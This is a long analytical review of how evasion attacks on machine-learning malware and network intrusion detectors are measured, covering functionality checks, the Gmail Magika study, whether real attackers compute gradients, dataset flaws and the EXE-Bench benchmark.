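Some malware samples do not work even before a generator alters them. They may need a server that has since shut down, or software that the test machine doesn't have. A tester who counts these samples as failures will overestimate how often the generator breaks malware.

Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, counted an altered sample as a success only if it evaded detection and still worked. Their generator changed files at the byte level, and they checked that the malware still worked by comparing VirusTotal behaviour reports for the original and altered versions. They then divided the number of successes by the number of samples given to the generator. Because their detectors had caught every original, this formula matches the valid evasion rate.

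However, their description of the exclusions is ambiguous. They mention the non-working samples in the original dataset and add "more than 90%" in brackets. If this means that more than 90% of the samples did not work, the researchers started with over 60,000 and kept a small and possibly unusual subset. If it means that more than 90% did work, they discarded fewer than 700. They also state in the same passage that all the remaining samples worked after alteration. If they removed any samples because the alteration had broken them, those failures are also missing from the denominator, and the rate is too high.

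The paper's sample counts are hard to reconcile. The paper lists 6,037 malware samples in one place and 6,307 in another. It also reports as many as 921 evading samples in one experiment on viruses, although the dataset lists only 659 viruses.

A tester can instead keep all the samples and run the unaltered ones as a control group. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) did this with Android malware in *PAD*. They chose 100 apps at random from each of two datasets, altered them with three generators, and ran every app with random taps. An altered app passed if it displayed the same activities as the original.

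| Dataset and test | Unaltered | First generator | Second generator | Third generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, installed | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| First dataset, passed | 80 | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Second dataset, installed | 86 | 84 | 86 | 83 |
| Second dataset, passed | 76 | 58 | 65 | 64 |

In the first dataset, 20 of the 100 apps failed before alteration. The third generator's functional rate on this dataset is 65% among all apps, 73% among those that installed, and 81% among those that passed unaltered. Li and colleagues report the 73%. The 81% is the best estimate of the alteration's own effect, assuming that the apps that failed unaltered also failed after alteration.

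The researchers then re-examined the failures by hand, because random tapping can make two runs differ for unimportant reasons. They describe no similar review of the apps that had passed. Reviewing only the failures can only raise the pass counts, so they may be somewhat too high.

### A retest of earlier Android generators

Scano and colleagues used their test on samples from three earlier generators. They listed the security-related functions in the original app, then ran it on the phone and recorded which of those functions it used. After resetting the phone, they ran the altered version and monitored the same functions. The altered app failed if the log contained a fatal error or a sign that the alteration had interfered with the run, or if any function recorded from the original was missing. The functions did not have to appear in the same order or the same number of times.

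The generators included ADE (2020), the method that Pierazzi and colleagues used in the Android experiment for their framework, and AdvDroidZero (2023). ADE's code could not produce a working app from the new data, so the researchers tested samples that its developers had published. The runtime tests took longer than the smoke tests, so the researchers ran them on no more than 50 apps from each set.

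| Samples | Rebuilt and installed | No fatal error in the logs | Matching traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, published samples | 100/100 | 20/50 | 8/50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after one repair | 100/100 | 0/50 | 0/50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100/100 | 50/50 | 32/50 (the text gives 38) |
| AdvDroidZero | 66/100 | 42/50 | 28/50 |

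The share of published ADE samples that count as working depends heavily on the test. All of them count if the tester only checks that they install, 40% if the tester reads the logs, and 16% if the tester compares traces. The sample is small, but the upper end of the 95% interval for the 16% figure is still only about 29%.

The original code for Pierazzi and colleagues' method produced only 4 apps from 100 attempts. After one repair it produced all 100, but none of the 50 tested would run. Scano and colleagues found that the method depended heavily on the versions of several Android tools, so some of these failures may come from running old code with newer software. These results don't show that the apps in the original experiment failed on the simulated phone used at the time.

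After the second repair, all 50 apps ran without a fatal error. The paper's table lists 32 that also matched the original's behaviour, but its text gives 38, so the functional rate is either 64% or 76%.

Of the researchers' own 50 altered apps, 46 passed the trace test, so working evasive samples do exist. Scano and colleagues attributed none of the four failures to the alterations. Two of the apps also failed when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without changes, and in the other two the recording tool had missed part of the behaviour. Similar problems could explain a few of the failures among the earlier generators' samples, and ordinary variation between runs could explain others, because the test compared one run of each version.

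### Correcting an evasion rate

Scano and colleagues used these functional rates to correct the evasion rates. In their own experiment, AdvDroidZero altered 100 apps that one classifier had detected, and 84 of them then evaded it. Multiplying this 84% by the functional rate of 28/50 (56%) gives a corrected evasion rate of 47%, though the paper prints 48%.

The multiplication assumes that working apps evade the classifier as often as broken ones. The experiment does not test this. If 84 of 100 altered apps evade the classifier and 56 of the 100 work, the number that do both could vary considerably:

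| Assumption | Working apps that evade | Broken apps that evade | Valid evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every broken app evades | 40 of 56 | 44 of 44 | 40% |
| Working and broken apps evade equally often | 47 of 56 | 37 of 44 | 47% |
| Every working app evades | 56 of 56 | 28 of 44 | 56% |

The error could go in either direction. Large alterations may both hide an app and break it, which would make broken apps evade more often. But if a generator keeps altering an app until the classifier misses it, the apps that never evade will have the most changes. Those apps may be the most likely to break, in which case the evading apps would work more often than average.

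The small sample adds uncertainty. With 28 passes out of 50, the 95% interval for the functional rate runs from about 42% to 69%. Even if working and broken apps evade equally often, the corrected evasion rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 58%. Without that assumption, the range widens to 26–69%.

The functional rate is also an average over two datasets, while the 84% comes from only one of them. AdvDroidZero changed about 3,800 components per app in that dataset and about 9,300 in the other. If more changes break more apps, the average understates how many apps still worked in the first dataset, and the correction lowers the 84% too much.

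The correction may be too mild, because on average only 66 of every 100 AdvDroidZero apps could be rebuilt and installed. The 50 apps in the runtime tests probably came from this installable group, because 42 of the 50 ran without a fatal error, and a random draw from all the apps would have included only about 33 that could run at all. If so, the functional rate over all attempts is 66% of 56%, or 37%. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 84 evading apps include any that failed to build. If they include such failures at the average rate, the valid evasion rate is closer to 31%.

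A tester can avoid most of these assumptions by checking whether the apps that evaded detection still work. The valid evasion rate equals the evasion rate multiplied by the share of evading samples that still work, whether or not working samples evade more easily. At four minutes a run, testing all 84 evading apps before and after alteration would take about 11 hours on one phone.

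## Deployed detectors and the behaviour of real attackers

An altered program that still works and evades a research model may fail against a commercial product, where the model is one part of a larger system. Vendors rarely let outsiders test these systems. Researchers who have tested them found weaknesses, but the available evidence suggests that criminals mostly get past detectors by simpler means.

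### A test of Gmail's malware scanning

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to help identify the file types of attachments. Running the most thorough scanners on every file would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first does a quick check for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, Magika and other tools identify the file's type, and the file goes to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika does not judge whether a file is malicious, but if it mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner that was not built to find malicious PDFs.

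Google had released Magika as open-source software, and Gmail was running the same model. The researchers therefore had white-box access to a deployed component, which few outsiders have. They worked with the Gmail team's permission and sent files only to their own accounts.

| Model under attack | Attacker's access | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, file validity ignored | Full | 5 | 90% |
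| Released model, seven file formats kept valid | Full | 13 | 90% |
| Private model, retrained in the same way | One substitute model | 10 | 35% |
| Private model with the new defence | 512 substitute models | 50 | 20% |

These percentages are the share of files whose type Magika got wrong, not evasion rates for malware. Most of the tests used a general collection of ten files from each of the 113 types that Magika recognised at the time. A misrouted malicious file might still trigger an alarm in the scanner that receives it.

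The only evidence on the whole system is one malicious PDF, which Gmail delivered to the researchers' second account. They had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners missed, and they made further changes to get it past Gmail's other checks. Those further changes could stop some recipients' computers from opening it. The account of the test does not include a result for the same file without the changes aimed at Magika, so it is hard to tell how much the Magika changes contributed. The test shows that the full system could be evaded, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

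Google then changed the model used in Gmail, which now scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the neural network reads them and no longer matches the public version. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. The drop from 90% to 20% overstates the effect of the scrambling, because the attacker also lost access to the model. Secrecy alone would not have been enough. When the researchers used many substitute models to attack a private model without scrambling, they succeeded almost as often as with a direct attack.

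Nasr and colleagues do not present the defence as complete, since an attacker could still succeed by obtaining the private model or by changing a large number of bytes, even at random. They argue that a defence is worthwhile if it makes the model hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system.

Another production test involved Google's detector for phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords), which issued more than 3.5 million browser warnings a week in July 2022. A page has to get past two classifiers to avoid a warning. Miao (2023) found that a technique published against an older version of the detector still worked against one of the two classifiers.

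### What a count of scanners can show

Researchers without access to a vendor's system often submit their samples to VirusTotal and count how many of its scanners raise an alarm. This is an easy way to test dozens of commercial products at once, and it can show whether an alteration also evades detectors other than the model it was designed to fool.

A fall in the number of scanners that flag a file is harder to interpret. If 50 of 70 scanners flag the original file and 30 flag the altered one, the number has fallen by 40%, but this is not an evasion rate for any detector. Some products license the same detection engine, so one engine's mistake can be counted several times. An organisation also runs only one or two of these products, so it needs to know which scanners missed the file rather than how many.

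Košťál and Jureček cautioned that the scanners may also differ from the products that customers install. Scanners can differ from one another too. Popular antivirus scanners had missed the PDF used in the Gmail test, but the researchers still treated Gmail's specialised PDF scanner as an obstacle.

Verdicts also change over time. Vendors update their products constantly, and VirusTotal shares submitted files with them, so the test itself can help them detect the sample. If a tester scans the original in January and the altered version in March, the difference includes the effect of two months of updates. Scanning both on the same day removes that effect, but the altered file still has the advantage of being new to every vendor. A randomly altered file is a useful control, because in results cited by Košťál and Jureček, random changes evaded commercial products more often than a trained generator's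 changes did. Without that control, a tester could credit the generator with evasions that needed no knowledge of any model.

Even a file that every scanner misses has not yet harmed anyone. In a conference talk on phishing, Apruzzese (2022) pointed out that a victim who reaches a fake page has not yet given anything away, and that most phishing attacks fail. Similarly, someone has to open a malicious file, and the program has to run and do its damage before anyone stops it.

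### The argument that attackers use simpler methods

The best-known challenge to research on adversarial samples is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by a group of academics and industry practitioners. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics against systems based on machine learning, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial samples a low priority. The paper grew out of a 2022 research seminar, where a speaker reported that practitioners had answered "Why do so?" when a survey asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems.

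Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial samples or gradients. They then turned to data from industry.

A security company gave researchers data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers had known for decades, but no sign that anyone had used gradients.

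The next case study describes Facebook's spam detection system, which had four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers were meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning was most useful in the last layer, which few events reached. The system also delayed its response and combined the results of several layers, so a spammer could not easily tell which action had caused a block. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, only a small share of malicious actions got through, and those took great effort.

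The remaining case was a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries, which research papers often use to measure the effort behind an attack, was therefore a poor measure of the time people spent on it.

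This argument concerns cost more than technical possibility. A criminal will choose the cheapest method that works, but Apruzzese and colleagues found that research paid little attention to cost. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 concerned adversarial machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. According to one comment the researchers quote, the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark, and searching for the alteration is cheap by comparison.

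Microsoft researchers Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after testing systems with millions of users. They had full access to the systems, but their attacks seldom succeeded on the first attempt. Many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. The researchers judged unsophisticated attacks more likely than adversarial samples and just as hard to stop. Much of their experience was in computer vision, so their findings support the general argument more than any claim about intrusion detectors.

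The same limitation applies to the three industry cases, which covered phishing and spam. elShehaby and Matrawy note that network detectors were not the paper's main subject. Phishers can change a page in minutes and see whether victims still arrive, while someone attacking a company's internal network may get only one chance, so the easiest method could differ between the two.

### How often outsiders can reach a model

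Whether an attacker can use gradients or queries depends partly on access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. A larger share, 34.6%, reported that outsiders had the access needed for attacks that do not require the model itself.

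In the survey, Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and they compared the answers with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Practitioners whose systems allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
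| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

(The other 19.1% did not answer.)

They conclude that most of the attacks assume a number of queries that few real systems allow. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000. The rows above 1,000 queries add up to 24.1% of practitioners. Access is therefore less common than much research assumes, but about a quarter of the systems allowed enough queries for at least ten of the 11 attacks.

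These figures describe AI systems in general, since only 13.7% of respondents worked in cybersecurity. They also cover only the forms of access respondents knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater.

Network intrusion detectors and malware detectors probably differ a great deal in how much access attackers have to them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes network detectors as internal systems that outsiders can neither inspect nor query. Malware detectors are often products that anyone can buy, so an attacker can install one on a private computer and test files against it, possibly without the vendor noticing.

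### Eight alleged real-world cases

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reviewed eight attacks that earlier work had presented as practical or real. Most came from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Only two of the eight involved malware or spam detectors.

In one case, outside researchers found that malware altered to resemble software trusted by Cylance, an antivirus product that uses machine learning, could pass as benign. The other case concerned a spam filter from Proofpoint. Researchers built a copy of the filter's model from information in the emails it had processed, then used the copy to make samples that also fooled the original. The attack did not involve other parts of Proofpoint's system, and Raff and colleagues considered the overall risk low. In both cases the researchers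 reported the weakness to the vendor, and the review gives no evidence that criminals had used it.

The clearest criminal case in the review was a fraud against a Chinese government tax system. The thieves used stolen photographs and faked video to defeat facial recognition, and obtained $77 million. They evaded a machine-learning model, but it was used to verify identities, not to detect intrusions.

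Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not pay for robust models, which cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They express the trade-off as an equation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are adversarial, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. They assume that every adversarial input fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on such inputs only as often as on any others. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two models are equally good when

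z = pA

With 95% accuracy and 1% adversarial inputs, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. But a missed intrusion can cost far more than a false alarm. If an error on an adversarial input costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The results for some invented values, with A still at 95%, vary enormously:

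| Adversarial share of inputs | Cost of an adversarial error | Largest accuracy loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Same as an ordinary error | 0.95 points |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times as much | 48 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | Same as an ordinary error | 0.001 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 times as much | 0.09 points |

The equation therefore supports either policy, depending on how often such attacks occur and how much damage they do. The review estimates both by judgement. Raff and colleagues accept that a large difference in cost can justify a robust model, and recommend considering one for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' software. They also regard robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies in the Cylance case, because the product was available to home users and therefore to attackers. The version published in October 2025 keeps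 their general conclusion that most applications may have no immediate need for robust models.

### Why missing cases are weak evidence

An attack that evades a detector raises no alarm, so the victim may never look for it. An analyst who later finds the altered file can seldom tell from it how the attacker chose the change, because the same change could come from a gradient, repeated queries or a lucky guess. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial samples after an attack.

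The phishing data were also limited to pages that the detector was uncertain about. The detector would confidently classify a very successful adversarial page as benign, so such a page would not have been among the 9,000. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers commonly use simple tricks, but much weaker evidence that they don't use sophisticated ones.

How strongly the lack of published cases counts against real use depends on how likely each case is to be noticed and reported, which nobody has measured. If criminals had used adversarial samples successfully 20 times, and each case had a 5% chance of being recognised and published, the chance of seeing no published case would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 200 cases, it would be less than 1 in 10,000. The lack of published cases would then be strong evidence against widespread use, but not against occasional use. If the chance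 of publication were only 0.5%, however, even 200 cases would all go unpublished about 37% of the time.

There is also some evidence that evasion does happen. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported evasion attacks on their systems. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML* (2023), the announcement of a talk by two of the researchers behind the gradients paper, lists 11 tactics that phishers were using to evade deep-learning detectors. It is therefore well documented that criminals evade learned detectors, at least for phishing, but there is no documented criminal attack on a malware or network detector in which a program computed the alteration.

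Attackers can search for evasions by querying a detector without computing gradients, and they can do this by hand, as the teams in the phishing competition did. This argument is strongest for antivirus products, which an attacker can test in private. It is weaker for a network detector inside a company, because the attacker may never learn whether an attempt raised an alarm. A transfer attack doesn't need the detector's verdicts, but its success is uncertain without them.

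Nasr and colleagues agree that adversarial samples are rarely an attacker's easiest option, but they present Magika, the model in the Gmail test, as an exception. A few bytes were enough to fool the public model, while evading the specialised scanners would have been much harder. An attacker's preference for simple tactics can therefore change when a vendor adds a new model or publishes an existing one.

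### Incident reports in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software originally designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. However, the NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no capability a typical criminal would lack.

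The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had given a similar account earlier that month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes him as saying that the danger arose "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He was concerned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a much larger scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

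These statements fit the argument that attackers prefer cheap methods that already work. They provide little direct evidence about detectors because they omit whether the victims used machine learning to detect attacks and how well it performed. An attacker who breaks in through an unpatched server may also have evaded a machine-learning detector, and a report on the unpatched server could leave that out.

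Falling costs could also weaken the argument. If engineering is the main expense of an evasion tool, AI agents that write and test software will make such tools cheaper to build. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that advances in the leading models had changed the risks for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the warning followed a test in which two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Success in that exercise, which measured the ability to break into systems, doesn't show that the models could evade a learned detector. But the industry evidence on what attackers find worthwhile dates from 2021 and 2022, when evasion tools took far more human labour to build.

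## Audits of datasets, benchmarks and published studies

Most evasion tests start from a public dataset of flows or files, so mistakes in the dataset affect the evasion rate. Researchers have found faulty records, duplicate records and features that reveal the label in some of the most popular datasets. Benchmarks and individual studies have other problems, and some of these change which detector ranks first.

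### Errors in CIC-IDS2017

CIC-IDS2017, the dataset behind Zaro's main experiment, covers 40 hours of traffic over five days. Its creators released the raw packets as well as the flow records, so other researchers could rebuild the flows and compare them. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen did this in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021) and reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic traces. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, by Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), reported many undocumented errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, including mistakes in how the creators had carried out the attacks. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset*, by Lanvin and colleagues, describes further flaws in the labels and in the packet capture. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) collects user complaints, including reports of duplicated packets, incoherent timestamps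 and outdated attack tools.

An error in building flows can distort what a detector learns. For example, if the software closes a flow too early, the last few packets become a separate flow with the same attack label. The detector may then learn to recognise these fragments, which contain little information about the attack.

Detection improved when Engelen and colleagues repeated standard machine-learning tests on their corrected data. *Network Intrusion Detection*, another analysis of CIC-IDS2017, rebuilt the flows with a new extraction tool and reports significant improvements for every algorithm tested. Errors in the original data had apparently made detection look harder than it was. Such errors could raise or lower an evasion rate. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 flows labelled as attacks, but 50 of them are mislabelled benign flows. If a generator alters those 50 until the detector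 classifies them as benign, the tester records 50 evasions, which adds five percentage points to the evasion rate although no attack got through.

Two studies that name the same dataset may also have used different data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that the class counts in published work on CIC-IDS2017 differed from those in the original release. Some researchers had left out entire attack types. Zaro also excluded two types, and removed flows with identical features but conflicting labels, since no detector could classify both copies correctly.

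### Duplicates and random splits

Repeated records usually make a detector look better than it is. If a random split puts one copy of a flow in the training data and another in the test data, the detector can get the test flow right by memorising it. Let s be the share of test flows with a copy in the training data, and a the detector's accuracy on the others. A detector that memorises perfectly then scores

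measured accuracy = s + (1 − s)a

If half the test flows have copies and the detector is right about 80% of the rest, it scores 90%.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, found that 722,725 of the 1,772,641 rows in N-BaIoT, a dataset on botnets of connected devices, repeated other rows. They removed these rows before testing. If they had kept them and randomly assigned 80% of all rows to training, between about 41% and 65% of the test rows would have had an exact copy in the training data. The share would be near 65% if every repeated row had one copy, and near 41% if all the copies were of a few rows. They did not measure how much the copies would have raised the scores.

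Duplicates also make an evasion test look larger than it is. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) altered 15,000 attack flows, but these contained only 8,350 distinct combinations of the features that their generator could change. The generator changes identical flows in the same way, so many of the 15,000 trials were probably repeats. Atif and Ali do not mention removing duplicates, so the test data may also contain copies of training flows.

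Removing exact copies leaves near-copies from the same attack session in the dataset. Splitting the data by time keeps more of these near-copies from appearing in both the training and test sets, and Zaro's convolutional network did worse when tested on later flows.

### Features that give away the label

Atif and Ali followed advice from a 2022 catalogue of common mistakes, *Dos and don'ts of machine learning in computer security*, by Arp, Quiring and colleagues. They tried to keep test data out of training, looked for features that predict the label but are unrelated to attacks, and tested their detectors on a second network.

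One suspicious feature was time to live, a counter in each packet. The sending computer's operating system sets its starting value, and every router along the way lowers it by one. In UNSW-NB15, different machines generated the benign traffic and the attacks, so a detector could use the counter to identify the machine without learning anything about what the traffic was doing.

Atif and Ali removed suspicious features in stages. At each stage, they trained XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on held-out flows from the same network and on flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

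| Features removed | F1-score, same network | F1-score, other network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (time to live) | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| 6 (also packet lengths) | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| 9 (also TCP flags and window sizes) | 0.997 | 0.812 |

The problem did not show in the score on the same network. With only two features removed, the detector missed 97% of the attacks on the other network.

The score of 0.812 is probably too optimistic. Atif and Ali chose the features based on how well XGBoost scored with them on the second network, then compared XGBoost with a language model on that same network. When they swapped the two datasets, training on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and testing on UNSW-NB15, XGBoost scored 0.073. They also used 4,000 flows from the test data to select the final version of the language model, which they acknowledge may have raised its scores slightly. Both choices let test data influence the detectors,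 one of the mistakes they had set out to avoid.

Other datasets contain similar shortcuts. Nassiri and colleagues found seven packet-length features in CIC-IDS2017 that could each separate benign from malicious flows with more than 97% accuracy, using a single threshold. One timing feature in N-BaIoT reached 98.9%. Nassiri and colleagues removed these features, but Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) kept both the timestamp and the flow's identifier in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. If an attack ran only at certain times during the recording, a detector can learn to recognise it from the timestamp.

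Shortcuts also distort evasion rates. If a detector relies on one revealing feature, the evasion rate depends mostly on whether the tester lets the generator change that feature. The rate will be high if the tester allows this and close to zero otherwise.

### What a test without benign traffic hides

A detector that flags everything as an attack detects 100% of altered attacks, so its evasion rate is zero. If the test set contains only attacks, the detector's precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is also 100%. Such a test would not reveal that the detector is useless.

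Atif and Ali first planned a test of this type, then added an untouched benign flow for every altered attack. They compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model they trained further to read each flow as a line of text. Their generator altered each attack by moving it partway towards the average benign flow.

| Test | Measure | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network | F1-score | 0.997 | 0.994 |
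| Other network | F1-score | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Other network | Attacks detected | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Other network | Benign flows flagged | 27.5% | 77.6% |
| Altered attacks, moved halfway | F1-score | 0.772 | 0.945 |
| Altered attacks, moved halfway | Benign flows flagged | 0.6% | 0.8% |

On the other network, the two detectors caught the same share of attacks, so they would have scored the same on a test without benign traffic. But RoBERTa also flagged more than three-quarters of the harmless flows. Half the test flows were attacks, so a detector that flagged every flow would have had an F1-score of 0.667. RoBERTa's was 0.658, which looks mediocre rather than terrible without that baseline.

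In the evasion test, by contrast, RoBERTa caught most of the altered attacks while flagging fewer than 1% of benign flows, so its detection rate did not come from flagging everything. The false-positive rate was the same at every perturbation budget because the benign flows and the threshold did not change. One measurement is therefore enough, provided that it uses the same threshold and network as the evasion test.

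Comparing the models at one budget gives an incomplete picture, because XGBoost's score fell to 0.619 when the attacks had moved 20% of the way, rose to 0.820 at 40%, and fell again to 0.655 at 70%. XGBoost's lead over RoBERTa on the unfamiliar network and its deficit on altered attacks were also measured against only one training run of RoBERTa.

### EXE-Bench

Comparisons of malware detectors often use different training files, test files and generators. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) removed many of these differences by training 30 detectors on the same data, drawn from 749,986 Windows programs in the 2017 version of EMBER. It split the programs at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. All 30 detectors analyse a file without running it.

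One of the detectors uses EMBER's hand-designed features with a set of decision trees. Five are neural networks that read the bytes directly, including one that treats them as an image. The other 24 are "certifiable" versions of four of these networks. A certifiable detector classifies many altered copies or separate pieces of a file and takes a vote. If the winning margin is large enough, a sufficiently small alteration to the file provably cannot change the result.

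Ponte and colleagues scored each detector from 0 to 1 on four measures. The first, performance, is the F1-score on the 2017 test files. They set the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate, except for the certifiable detectors, which have to use the majority vote. The second, performance over time, averages the F1-score over files dated from 2019 to 2022, with more weight on periods that have more files. Early 2022 gets 43% of the weight. The newer files came from a different collection, so a fall in this score may partly reflect how the two collections were made.

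The robustness score was based on 5,000 unpacked programs from the test set. Packing compresses or encrypts a program, so its real code appears only when it runs. A genetic algorithm altered each program, using at most 500 queries. The alterations ranged from small edits to adding several megabytes of material from benign programs.

The perturbation budget ε is the number of bytes that the generator inserts, deletes or replaces. If DR(ε) is the share of altered programs that the detector still catches at that budget, then robustness is the area under the curve, divided by the largest budget:

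R = (1 / ε_max) × ∫ DR(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

In practice, Ponte and colleagues estimated the area from the budgets they had tested. An invented detector shows how this works:

| Bytes changed | Altered programs still detected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 million | 80% |
| 2 million | 60% |
| 4 million | 50% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.875 for the first million bytes, 0.70 for the second, and 1.10 for the last two million. The total is 2.675, and dividing by 4 gives a robustness score of 0.67.

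The score depends almost entirely on large alterations. In this example, changes of up to 4,096 bytes cover only 0.1% of the scale. A detector could miss every program altered within that range and still score about 0.67 if it did as well as before on the larger alterations. Ponte and colleagues consider models unreliable if they fail after a few changed bytes, but such a failure alone barely lowers the score.

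The published formula for DR(ε) is also ambiguous. It divides the number of detected samples within the budget by the number of samples in the test set. This works if the set contains only samples made at that budget. If it contains samples made at all budgets, even a perfect detector would start near zero and could not score 1, contrary to the paper's description.

### What the benchmark found

These are the scores for eight of the 30 detectors, with the speed measure explained below:

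| Detector | Type | Performance | Over time | Robustness | Speed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | Hand-designed features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | Raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn, fixed-size pieces | Certifiable | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | Raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
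| ResNet18 | Bytes as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| BBDnn, random deletion | Certifiable | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| MalConv, random deletion | Certifiable | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

MalConv and the EMBER trees perform equally well on ordinary test files but very differently on altered ones. Ponte and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge, encoded in hand-designed features, still helps in this field. However, the benchmark includes only one detector with such features, and that detector also uses a different learning algorithm from the networks.

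BBDnn may be robust simply because it reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file, while MalConv reads about two megabytes. Material added after BBDnn's cutoff cannot affect its output, so the generator may have used much of its budget on bytes that the model never read. A generator designed for BBDnn might do better, a possibility that Ponte and colleagues raise but do not test.

The certifiable detectors had an easier test than the others. Ponte and colleagues tested them with samples that the generator had made against the other detectors, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. For 24 of the 30 models, robustness therefore measures only resistance to transferred samples. Despite this advantage, all the certifiable versions of BBDnn scored lower than BBDnn itself. The researchers suggest that added material from benign programs filled many of the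 pieces, whose votes outnumbered those of the rest. They did not compute the guarantees that these methods offer, which for one type would have required about 4,000 random copies of each file.

Ponte and colleagues do not report running the altered programs. They describe the alterations as preserving functionality. They also avoided packed files to reduce the risk of corruption and left out a generator known to damage its samples, but these precautions do not establish what share of the altered programs still worked. Earlier tests by Kozák, one of the co-authors, showed that the same type of alteration can leave nearly all programs working or break most of them, depending on the software that applies it.

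A broken program unfairly lowers a detector's robustness score if it evades detection, and if caught, it raises the score without showing that the detector can stop a working attack. Broken programs could therefore change the ranking of detectors if they evade some more often than others.

### Scores that combine several measures

EXE-Bench's combined score is the average of performance, performance over time, robustness and speed. If a detector takes t seconds per file on an ordinary processor, its speed score is

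I = e^(−t)

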